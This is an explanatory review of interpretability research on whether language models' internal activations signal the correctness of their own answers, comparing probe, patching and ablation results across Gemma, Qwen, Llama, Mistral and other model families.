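# Whether language models' internal signals of their own correctness generalise across model families, sizes and depths

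## What self-evaluative representations are and how researchers look for them

A self-evaluative representation is information inside a language model about whether an answer it has given, or is about to give, is correct. This information is in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while turning input text into output text. Anyone with a copy of the model can record them. Since the early 2020s, several research groups have found that a simple formula applied to these activations separates many of a model's right answers from its wrong ones, often better than the confidence the model states when asked.

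Each such finding comes from particular models, and language models differ in size, number of layers and training. They also come in families, which are groups of models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe, such as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 or Meta's Llama 3. A signal found in one model could be specific to that model, or it could be something that most models develop as they learn to answer questions. If most models develop it, a method for catching errors in one might also work in others.

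### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. It gives each token a starting vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token position as having a running vector, called the residual stream, and much later work has adopted this description. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in, so the vector after layer 20 is the starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers have added.

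Each layer has one part that processes each position separately and another, attention, that moves information between positions. In models that write text from left to right, attention is causal, meaning that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

This makes some positions much more useful to a researcher than others. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used a prompt containing a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, and an instruction to verify the answer with a single letter, Y or N. They recorded the residual stream at the line break, which they call the post-answer newline. Attention can bring information to that position from the whole question and answer, but not from the instruction, which comes later. Any information there about whether the answer is right must therefore have arisen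 without the request to check it.

The last token of the answer can draw on nearly the same text as the newline that follows it. But because that token is part of the answer, its vector mixes what the answer says with any evaluation of it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) therefore concentrated on the newline in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

### Three targets that often share one name

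Papers on "self-knowledge" or "correctness" try to predict different things. Some predict whether the model will answer correctly, using activations at the end of the question, before it generates an answer. Others predict whether an existing answer is right, using activations at the answer or just after it. A few predict whether the model will judge its own answer wrong when asked, so the label is the model's verdict, regardless of whether the answer is right.

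Suppose a model that picks its words partly at random is asked "What is the capital of Connecticut?" 30 times, and it answers "Hartford" 20 times and "New Haven" 10 times. A perfect forecast made at the end of the question would give a two-in-three chance of a correct answer in every run, because the vector at that position is identical in all of them. In one of the runs, the model wrongly answers "New Haven" and, when asked to verify that answer, replies "Y". A probe that perfectly predicted the model's verdicts would label this wrong answer correct.

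When researchers make the model choose the most probable token at every step, it has only one answer per question, so the labels "will be right" and "is right" coincide. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used this method. The information available at each position still differs, since a vector at the end of the question cannot contain anything about an answer that the model has yet to write. The model's verdict on its own answer can also differ greatly from the truth, however the tokens are chosen. In the verification experiment of Kumaran and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 27B endorsed 68% of its own wrong answers.

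### Reading a signal with a linear probe

The usual instrument is a linear probe, a simple classifier that turns a vector into a single score:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the residual stream vector at a chosen token and layer, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant b to get a score. A high score predicts, for example, "correct". Training adjusts only w and b, not the model.

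Researchers choose the weights in several ways. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues averaged the vectors for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as w. They set b so that a score of zero falls halfway between the averages. Kumaran and colleagues used logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best predict the labels, with a penalty on large weights. Both methods are deliberately simple. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that a more powerful classifier can score well by memorising surface patterns in its training examples, and its score then reflects the classifier more than the language model.

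Even a linear probe can memorise its training labels. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,584 weights, one for each number in the residual stream vector, and Kumaran and colleagues tested the model on 3,500 trivia questions. When a probe has more weights than examples, some choice of weights will fit almost any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Researchers guard against this with cross-validation. They split the questions into, for example, five parts of 700, train the probe on four parts and use it to score the fifth, then repeat until every question has been scored by a probe that was not trained on it.

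Most papers grade those scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. Suppose a probe gives three right answers the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two wrong answers the scores 0.9 and −0.6. Of the six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer scores higher in all but one, where 0.3 is paired with 0.9. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

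AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding 100 to it changes nothing, and no one has to choose a threshold above which an answer is predicted to be correct. This is convenient for comparing models, whose raw probe scores may not share a scale. However, AUROC ignores calibration. A probe that rates every answer between 97% and 99% likely to be right can have an excellent AUROC even if those percentages are useless as probabilities.

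### Early work

Tests of what models can predict about their own answers took their present form at Anthropic, where Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, defined two quantities. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, and P(True) is the probability it assigns to a proposed answer being true. To estimate P(IK), they added an output to models of up to 52 billion parameters and retrained the whole model with it, so this was not a probe of an unaltered model. After training on trivia alone, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia but only 0.606 on a story-completion task, and they acknowledged that it might partly be learning how hard a question is for anyone. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the models unchanged and trained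 a small neural network on hidden-layer activations to label statements true or false. On topics absent from its training, it averaged 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model. Most of the statements came from tables of facts, so the work bears more on truth in general than on signals about a model's own answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed answers that four models wrote freely on ten datasets, and found that performance depended heavily on which token the probe read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", for example, the signal peaks at "Hartford". For one Mistral model on trivia, a probe at the exact answer scored 0.85, against 0.71 at the last token of the response. Probes moved from one task to another rarely beat a simple measure based on output probabilities, except between tasks that call on similar skills,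 such as two kinds of factual recall. They concluded that a model holds several skill-specific signals of truth and no universal one.

### Testing whether the model uses the signal

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov traces this limitation to the procedure, in which researchers train the probe after the model and nothing ties the pattern it finds to the computation that produces the model's output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this for linguistic properties by removing the information and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. It found that good probe performance did not guarantee that the model relied on the information.

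*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the gap by splitting a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many simpler components. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, not far above the 1% for random features.

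So researchers also intervene on the model's activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run of the model with activations saved from another run, and observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run shifts the output towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two runs.

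To test self-evaluation, researchers usually start by disrupting the model's processing. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer in the verification prompt with an average over 100 other trials, after which the model's verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They then restored the original vector at one position and one layer. If the verdicts recover, that vector is sufficient, at least in this setting, to restore the behaviour. At two positions after the newline, probes could decode the coming verdict, but restoring the vector did not recover the verdicts. The information may have spread to those positions without any later step depending on it.

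Mean ablation instead starts from an intact run. The researcher replaces one activation with its average over many trials and checks whether the behaviour breaks. If it does, the behaviour depended on whatever was specific to that activation. If it does not, the result is harder to interpret, because two positions may carry the same information and removing it from one leaves it in the other. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows mathematically that patching has a similar limitation, since changing one site at a time can miss some effects that arise only when sites act together.

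### What it means for a signal to generalise across models

The weakest claim is that the signal exists in another model. To establish this by replication, researchers record activations in the second model, label its answers and train a new probe on this data. A good AUROC then shows that the second model's activations also contain information about correctness. The new probe is trained independently of the first, so the two models may encode that information differently. Researchers also have to keep the rest of the experiment the same. *ChainSearch* (2026) defines a "correctness direction" by the kind of correctness, the token position, the method of finding the direction and the component of the model. If one of these changes along with the model, either change could explain a failed replication.

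Another claim is that the signal appears at a comparable depth in different models, and testing this requires a common scale. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers and Gemma 3 27B has 62, so layer 20 is 71% of the way through Qwen but 32% of the way through Gemma. Researchers therefore usually compare relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers, although two models may not use the same fraction of their layers for the same work.

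The most demanding claim is that the same readout works in both models. Researchers test this with probe transfer, applying a probe from one model to another without retraining it on the second model's labels. Copying the probe's weights unchanged is likely to fail. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis: one could rotate all its vectors, rotate the model's weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The original probe would then point in the wrong direction. A probe trained on Qwen 2.5 7B cannot be copied directly to Gemma 3 27B, because the probe has 3,584 weights and Gemma's activation vectors have 5,376 numbers. Probe transfer therefore requires a map from one model's activations to the other's.

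## One experiment repeated in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B

In spring 2026, a team led by Dharshan Kumaran at Google DeepMind published two papers on what happens inside a language model just after it finishes an answer. Both study Gemma 3 27B in most detail and repeat the main experiments in Qwen 2.5 7B, which comes from a different developer and has about a quarter as many parameters. The March paper is about the confidence a model states when asked. The April paper examines whether a model detects its own errors and can correct them, and compares the two models more fully.

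### Where stated confidence comes from

When a model rates its answer "Highly likely" to be correct, it may work out the rating at that moment from the question and answer, or it may retrieve an assessment it made before anyone asked for a rating. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues tested these possibilities with a prompt containing a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a newline, and a long instruction to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended in a colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

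The researchers began with steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream and watching how the output changes. They built the vector by averaging the activations from 25 trials with very high ratings and subtracting the average from 25 trials with very low ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply encode the difference between right and wrong answers. At the newline, adding the vector raised Gemma's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the closing colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token directly after the newline had no effect.

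They also copied the newline's activation from one trial into another. An activation from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating in a high-confidence trial, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between trials with similar confidence changed the rating much less. The question and answer in the receiving prompt stayed the same, so the newline must carry information about confidence as well as the content of the answer.

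To trace the information's route, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions. Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. In a shortened prompt, stopping the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28, and stopping the colon from attending to the newline changed about 21%, at layers 30 to 36. This suggests that information passes from the answer to the newline and then to the colon. In the full prompt, however, stopping the colon from attending to the newline had no effect, probably because the more than a hundred tokens between them can relay the information. Each block left most ratings unchanged, so other routes may also contribute.

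Activations at the newline contain information about the model's stated confidence beyond that in the probabilities it gave the answer tokens. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the logarithms of these probabilities in six ways. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the newline activations explained a further 38%.

The team repeated the steering, patching, ablation and swapping experiments in Qwen. The newline again had effects that the next token lacked, and the colon again mattered at later layers, although steering had a weaker effect than in Gemma. They also tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Restoring or swapping the newline's activation changed Magistral's stated confidence, but ablating it did not. Probes found similar information at the end of the written reasoning,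 so the model may be able to derive its confidence from there when the newline is ablated.

### First-order and second-order confidence

The April paper, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, borrows a distinction from decision neuroscience. In a first-order account, the same evidence produces both a choice and the confidence in it. For example, someone judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right picks the side with more evidence and feels confident in proportion to that evidence. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the choice and can disagree with it. A person may blurt out "New Haven" as the capital of Connecticut and then recognise the mistake. Kumaran and colleagues compare generating an answer to recall, and evaluating it to recognition.

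A language model's first-order signal is the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable next token, so it wrote "New Haven" because this signal favoured it. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this signal alone cannot be used to detect an error.

That conclusion is too strong, because the first-order signal can show that the chosen answer is doubtful even though it cannot favour a different one. Suppose a model gives "New Haven" a probability of 40% and divides the remaining 60% among other cities. "New Haven" is its best guess, but it is more likely to be wrong than right, and a simple threshold on the probability would flag it. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this point with evidence from four models that process images as well as text. In three perceptual tasks and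 one memory task, the gap between the scores of the possible answers behaved as a good measure of confidence should, including in how it differed between correct choices and errors. Measurements are therefore needed to determine whether Gemma and Qwen also have a second-order signal.

Kumaran and colleagues tested how well the average log-probability of the answer tokens and the model's stated confidence each predict its later verdict on its own answer. In Gemma, stated confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.800 compared with 0.665 for log-probability. In Qwen, log-probability was better, at 0.750 compared with 0.703. Combining the two measures improved prediction in both models, so stated confidence adds information beyond log-probability in each, but Qwen's verdicts follow its output probabilities more closely than Gemma's do.

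The two models' results are more alike when the comparison includes only wrong answers. Log-probability, which measures how strongly the model preferred its answer, barely predicted which errors the model would catch, at 0.530 in Gemma and 0.534 in Qwen. Stated confidence predicted this better, at 0.703 and 0.655. This is better evidence for a second signal, because log-probability cannot explain why the model rejects some errors and accepts others.

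### Three prompts for each question

The April experiment put each question to the model in three stages. First, the model gave an answer, usually of one to three tokens, and chose one of the ten confidence classes. The prompt forbade reasoning. Next, the model judged that answer in the Y/N verification prompt. Finally, it saw the question, its answer and its verdict, and could change or repeat its answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked both the first and final answers against the answer key.

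Greedy decoding matters most for the last stage. With random sampling, a second answer might be right only because the model sampled again. Greedy decoding rules this out, so any change in the answer must come from a difference in the prompt.

However, the last prompt not only includes the model's verdict but also drops the ban on reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues note that second answers often contained reasoning or hedging. Some of the improvement may therefore come from written reasoning rather than a stored evaluation of the first answer.

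Gemma, with 62 layers, answered 7,227 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. It got 75.5% right on the first attempt and 79.2% on the second, a gain of 3.7 percentage points. Qwen, with 28 layers, answered 3,500 questions and went from 58.5% to 63.2%, a gain of 4.7 points. Qwen improved more, but it also had a larger share of wrong answers to correct.

To measure how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones, the team used d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. It compares how often the model endorses right answers with how often it endorses wrong ones, after converting both rates to positions on a normal curve:

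d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

Qwen endorsed 95.0% of its right answers and 50.4% of its wrong ones. The z-scores of these rates are 1.64 and 0.01, and the difference between them, d′, is 1.63. If a model's verdicts were unrelated to correctness, d′ would be 0. Gemma's d′ was almost the same, at 1.67.

### Probing the newline

Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on activations at the newline, separately for each model. The main results come from layer 30 in Gemma and layer 20 in Qwen. They compared each probe with a baseline that used only information from outside the activations, such as the answer's log-probability and the stated confidence. For predicting verdicts on all answers, the baseline also included whether the first answer was right. For predicting whether a changed answer would succeed, it included how strongly the model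 had preferred Y or N.

| Prediction (AUROC) | Gemma baseline | Gemma probe | Qwen baseline | Qwen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y/N verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 | 0.860 | 0.961 |
| Y/N verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 | 0.646 | 0.917 |
| Second answer is right, after changing a wrong one | 0.475 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.679 |

The results for wrong answers are the most informative about error detection. In both models, a probe can separate the errors the model will catch from those it will miss, and it does this well using activations that precede the request to verify. Since every answer in this group is wrong, the probe cannot succeed by separating right answers from wrong ones.

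The probe mainly predicts the model's verdict. In Gemma, its score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model preferred Y over N, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. In Qwen, the correlation with the strength of the verdict was also 0.91. An AUROC of 0.986 therefore does not mean that correctness can be read from the newline with near-perfect accuracy.

The probes were much weaker at predicting successful corrections. But stated confidence and verdict strength barely predicted them at all, so even the probes' modest score means that the activations contain some information not expressed in the model's output.

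These figures do not show that either model has the stronger signal. Qwen's probe has the higher AUROC, but Gemma's exceeds its baseline by more (0.139 against 0.104). The two groups of changed answers also contain different questions, because the models made different errors.

Kumaran and colleagues report two different baselines for Qwen. The main text compares a probe score of 0.774 for correction success with a baseline of 0.568, a lead of 0.206. The detailed results table in the appendix gives the same probe score but a baseline of 0.719, which reduces the lead to 0.055. Both comparisons cover all wrong answers, including those the model left unchanged, which are easy to predict because they remain wrong. The figures above for changed answers, which come from the appendix, avoid this problem.

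### Restoring the signal

For the patching experiments, the team hid the answer from each model and then restored one original activation at a time. In March, they had defined a measure of how much each restoration brings back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

"Clean" is the score in an undisturbed run, "corrupted" is the score with the answer hidden, and "patched" is the score after restoring one activation. For the newline, the best results were:

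- Gemma: (0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) = 0.80 / 1.08, or 74%
- Qwen: (1.25 − 0.83) / (1.44 − 0.83) = 0.42 / 0.61, or about 70%

These scores are all d′ values. The clean scores are lower than the 1.67 and 1.63 given earlier because the patching experiments have their own baseline runs.

The percentages are similar, but they describe gaps of very different sizes. Hiding the answer removed almost all of Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (its d′), while Qwen kept more than half of its own. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that Qwen can still judge from the question, which is not hidden. A model that tends to reply N to obscure questions will reject many of its errors without reading the answers.

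A recovery of 70% in Qwen therefore means that restoring the newline recovers 70% of the part of error detection that depended on seeing the answer, not 70% of all Qwen's error detection. Restoring the newline added 0.42 to d′ in Qwen, about half of the 0.80 it added in Gemma.

The recovery figure also depends on the behaviour being measured. In the March experiments, restoring Gemma's newline at layer 25 recovered only 24% of its stated confidence. Some of the difference may arise because a Y/N verdict needs less detail than a choice among ten classes, but the two experiments also used different prompts and trials.

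Two other positions could restore the verdicts. The table below gives the highest d′ for each position, the layer where it occurred, and the recovery calculated from these rounded values.

| Position restored | Gemma d′ | Gemma layer | Gemma recovery | Qwen d′ | Qwen layer | Qwen recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 1.23 | 15 | 106% | 1.19 | 10 | 59% |
| Newline | 0.89 | 30 | 74% | 1.25 | 15 | 69% |
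| Final prompt token | 1.25 | 35 | 107% | 1.45 | 19 | 102% |

In both models, the best layer is earliest for the last answer token, later for the newline and latest for the final token of the prompt. This order is consistent with the model evaluating its answer, carrying the result forward and then using it to choose Y or N. The newline's best layer is near the middle of the network in both. Restoring the token directly after the newline had no effect in either model.

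The order of the effects is more similar across the two models than their strengths are. The last answer token restored more than the newline in Gemma, but slightly less in Qwen. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for a shared sequence than for each position contributing the same share in both models.

### Removing the signal

Mean-ablating the newline changed d′ by at most 0.062 in Gemma and 0.14 in Qwen at any layer tested. On their own, these results suggest that the newline is unimportant.

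This is probably because the last answer token carries the same information. Later tokens can attend to either position, so if the newline contains only an average, they can still get the information from the answer. Removing the newline therefore does little when the answer is available, even though restoring it helps when the answer is hidden.

Ablating the last answer token did far more damage, lowering d′ to −0.21 at layer 22 in Gemma and −0.30 at layer 10 in Qwen. That token is part of the answer, so the damage may come from losing the evaluation, the answer itself, or both.

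The team therefore ablated both positions together. The results were most informative at layers where ablating the last answer token alone had become less harmful. At layer 27 in Gemma, ablating that token left d′ at 0.82, and ablating the newline as well reduced it to 0.31. At layer 15 in Qwen, the corresponding scores were 0.93 and 0.45. Ablating the newline lowered d′ by about half a point in each model, but only when the last answer token was also ablated. This is good evidence that both models use the newline as a second source.

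In the March experiments on stated confidence, by contrast, ablating the newline alone partly disrupted Gemma's ratings. d′ may be the less sensitive measure, because a small disturbance could move a rating from "Highly likely" to "Very good chance" without changing a Y to an N. A model may also need the newline more for some kinds of report than for others.

### How much the second model adds

A new probe also detects the signal in Qwen, which comes from a different developer than Gemma, and the patching and ablation results follow the same general pattern in both models. This is stronger evidence than a second good probe score alone, because the interventions connect the information to each model's behaviour.

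However, the comparison cannot show why the remaining results differ. Qwen belongs to another family, is smaller, has fewer layers and answers fewer questions correctly, and the researchers tested it on fewer questions. For example, the verdict probe scored 0.986 in Gemma and 0.961 in Qwen. Gemma's size might have produced a clearer signal, but Gemma's probe also had about twice as many training examples, and any of the other differences could matter too.

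Thousands of questions make the measurements within each model fairly precise, but the comparison still covers only two models. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with the same questions in Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes to isolate the effect of size, and in models of similar size and accuracy from different developers to isolate the effect of family. Magistral is close to Gemma in size, but it reasons before answering, and the team tested only its stated confidence.

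Kumaran and colleagues tested a second task, MNLI, only in Gemma, although they describe their findings as replicating across both models and tasks. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers analysed the 3,395 "neutral" trials, because Gemma rarely changed its answer on the others. A newline probe predicted Gemma's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.868, against 0.534 for stated confidence alone. In predicting whether a changed wrong answer became correct, the probe reached 0.862 and the baseline 0.512.

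The probes transferred between tasks in only one direction. A verdict probe trained on MNLI scored 0.934 on the trivia questions, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on trivia, but the trivia probe scored only 0.587 on MNLI. So even within one model, when both tasks have a signal, a probe trained on one may not work on the other. The team did not test Gemma's probe on Qwen.

Gemma was also tested on wrong answers written by GPT-4o, which the prompt attributed to another "candidate". It detected these more easily than its own errors. Its d′ was 1.78 for its own answers to these 1,929 questions, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for answers unrelated to the question. The model can therefore evaluate answers it did not produce. A check of how well an answer fits the question would explain this result, but only Gemma has been tested this way so far.

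In another Gemma-only test, Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the probe merely detects how much the model knows about a question. They sampled 20 answers per question and counted how many were right. Adding the newline signal to this count, stated confidence and other measures still improved predictions of whether Gemma would change its answer, raising the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958.

They also report that a probe for the verdict and a probe for this kind of knowledge had almost perpendicular weights. This is weaker evidence than the regression, because the scores from two perpendicular probes can still rise and fall together when the activations are correlated. The same regression control would be particularly useful in Qwen, where so much of the error detection survived when the answer was hidden.

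### Later tests

A follow-up by the same lead author, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), changes the interpretation of the signal. Models answered multiple-choice questions and later decided whether to give each answer to an imagined user or say "I don't know". A probe in Gemma 4 31B, applied immediately after the answer and before any mention of this decision, predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness at the same position reached only 0.66. Gemma 3 27B showed a similar pattern.

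Kumaran concludes that the state after the answer reflects the model's readiness to stand by the answer more than the answer's correctness. This fits the April results, in which the signal at the newline tracked the verdict much more closely than the truth. "Error detection" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the signal, since a model can be ready to stand by a mistake.

In the follow-up, Kumaran also extracted one direction for stated confidence and another for output confidence in both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The cosine similarity between the two directions (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular) was about 0.80 in Gemma 3, near the layer where the decision was easiest to read, but only 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4. A signal's relation to other signals may therefore change between successive models from one developer, even when the signal appears in both.

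In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) ran an independent test on Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. For each question about mathematics or film actors, Lu sampled eight answers, chose one right and one wrong, and asked the model to judge both. Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the request for a judgement.

Lu then focused on cases where the model confidently misjudged its own answer, either rejecting a right one or endorsing a wrong one. On held-out questions, a direction fitted to the model's judgements predicted those judgements in all eight combinations of model and subject, with AUROCs from 0.649 to 0.915. This extends one part of the Gemma and Qwen result to two more model families, where information present before the request also predicts the judgement.

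Correctness was harder to isolate. Lu fitted a direction to the difference between right and wrong answers in one subject and applied it to the other. A true measure of correctness should score right answers that the model rejected higher than wrong answers that it endorsed. In all eight tests, the direction more often scored the wrong answers higher. The tests used only cases where the model's confident judgement conflicted with the correct answer, so they do not estimate how often a correctness probe would fail in ordinary use. They do show that a probe trained on correctness labels can still follow which answers the model endorses when endorsement and correctness disagree.

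Lu's study supports the finding that a coming verdict can be read early. However, Lu did not intervene on the activations or test the newline, so the study does not show whether other models use the newline as Gemma and Qwen appear to.

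## Correctness probes across many model families

The experiments on Gemma and Qwen examine one signal closely in two models. Other studies cover more models in less detail, usually by training a separate probe for each. They find a correctness signal in almost every model they test, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Their results are much less consistent on whether a probe trained on one set of questions works on another, even within the same model.

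### Supplied answers in 11 models

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained logistic regression probes on 11 models from five families: GPT-2, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They gave each model questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each followed by a right or wrong answer from the dataset. The probes took the residual stream at the last token as input. During cross-validation they kept all the answers to a question in the same fold, so no probe was tested on a question used to train it.

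The probes here predict whether an existing answer is right, but the model being probed did not write that answer, much as in the test where Gemma judged answers by GPT-4o. This shows whether a model has information about which answers are right. It does not show whether the model has the same information when it makes its own mistakes.

All 11 probes did far better than chance. The AUROC was 0.80 to 0.84 for the three GPT-2 models and 0.91 to 0.97 for the eight newer ones, and was highest for Llama 3.2 3B. The GPT-2 models are the smallest and oldest, and the only ones without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), so any of these differences could help explain their lower scores.

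The researchers then tested how much of the activation vector a probe needs. They used partial least squares to find the directions in which the vectors vary most closely with the labels "right" and "wrong", and trained a probe on only the first few. In every model, the best number of directions was between two and eight, out of at least 768. Using more made the probes worse. GPT-2's score fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32, while Qwen2.5 14B's fell by only about 0.01.

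Adding directions cannot remove information, so the decline must come from the probe fitting noise in its training examples. The figure of two to eight therefore depends partly on how many labelled answers were available. With more labels, additional directions might improve the probe.

Within this small space, the researchers could replace the trained probe with a simple rule. They averaged the vectors for right answers and those for wrong answers, then scored a new answer by its distance from each average:

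score = e^(−distance to right average) / (e^(−distance to right average) + e^(−distance to wrong average))

Suppose there are two dimensions, the right answers average (1, 2), the wrong ones average (−1, 1), and a new answer lies at (1, 1). Its distances from these averages are 1 and 2, respectively. The score is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.135), or about 0.73, so the rule predicts that the answer is right. An answer equally far from both averages would score 0.5.

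This rule came within 0.02 AUROC of the trained probe in the nine models where Cho and colleagues compared them. More flexible classifiers did no better. In all nine, then, right and wrong answers form two clusters that differ mainly in their centres, although each model has its own averages.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) also studied existing answers, comparing probes with output probabilities in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It sampled many answers to each question and measured how often each method scored a right answer above a wrong one. Probes did better by an average relative gap of 40%. A gap of that size would mean, for example, that the probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly and output probabilities ranked 50% correctly. All three models had a gap, but its size varied widely.

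### Forecasts before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead tried to predict whether the model's upcoming answer would be right. They took activations at the last token of the question in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two are Llama models, two are Mistral models, and two are Qwen models, one of which DeepSeek trained further on reasoning. For each model, they fitted a direction to TriviaQA questions, then applied it unchanged to five other question sets.

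| Model (AUROC) | Trivia | Cities | Birth years | Olympic medals | Simple arithmetic | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
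| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

The direction worked on trivia in every model and carried over well to questions such as which country a city is in. In five of the six models, it did better on these city questions than on the trivia it came from. It was weaker on questions about Olympic medals, such as which country won the men's team gymnastics in 1948.

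The trivia direction predicted success on sums like "What is 5 plus 2?" at least as well as on most of the factual questions, but it failed on GSM8K, a set of word problems that take several steps to solve. One likely reason is that the activations are taken at the end of the question, before the model has done most of the working. The direction also seems to be wrong for these problems. A classifier based on it was about 50% accurate on GSM8K, but one trained on GSM8K reached 65% to 67%, so the activations contain some information about success.

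Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer. The questions that got this reply tended to have the lowest scores, below those the model answered incorrectly. The direction may therefore reflect the model's readiness to answer as well as its chance of being right. Similarly, Gemma's activations after an answer tracked its willingness to stand by it.

### Answers in the middle of reasoning

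Reasoning models write out long working and often reach several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations show which of these answers are right. They split the working wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt, then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each part and judge whether it was correct. For each of six models, they trained probes on the final layer's vector at the end of each part. Five are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model, and the sixth is Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

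These probes also predict whether an existing answer is right, but this time the model wrote the answer itself. The researchers allowed the probes to be small neural networks, but tuning often selected a linear one. They report AUROCs above 0.7 for every model and dataset, although a more detailed table gives 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on logic puzzles. The probe for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen exceeded 0.9 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but this result is based on only 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems.

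The scores were also useful as probabilities. On average, they differed from the actual share of right answers by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. The Llama 8B model often kept working after its activations indicated a right answer, so stopping it once the score passed 0.85 saved about 24% of the generated tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%.

Zhang and colleagues trained a second probe on the same model, using activations from earlier in each attempt to predict whether the coming answer would be right. Its accuracy rose from about 65% a tenth of the way through the attempt to 79% at the end. About 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always guessing "right" would be almost as accurate as the probe was at the end. The AUROC, which does not reward such guessing, also rose as the answer approached, and this is better evidence that the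 predictions improve.

These probes show that correctness in mathematics can be predicted from activations. The Llama 8B probe reached 0.82 on GSM8K, where the trivia direction had failed. However, the probe was trained on GSM8K and applied after the working, and the study does not separate the effects of these two advantages.

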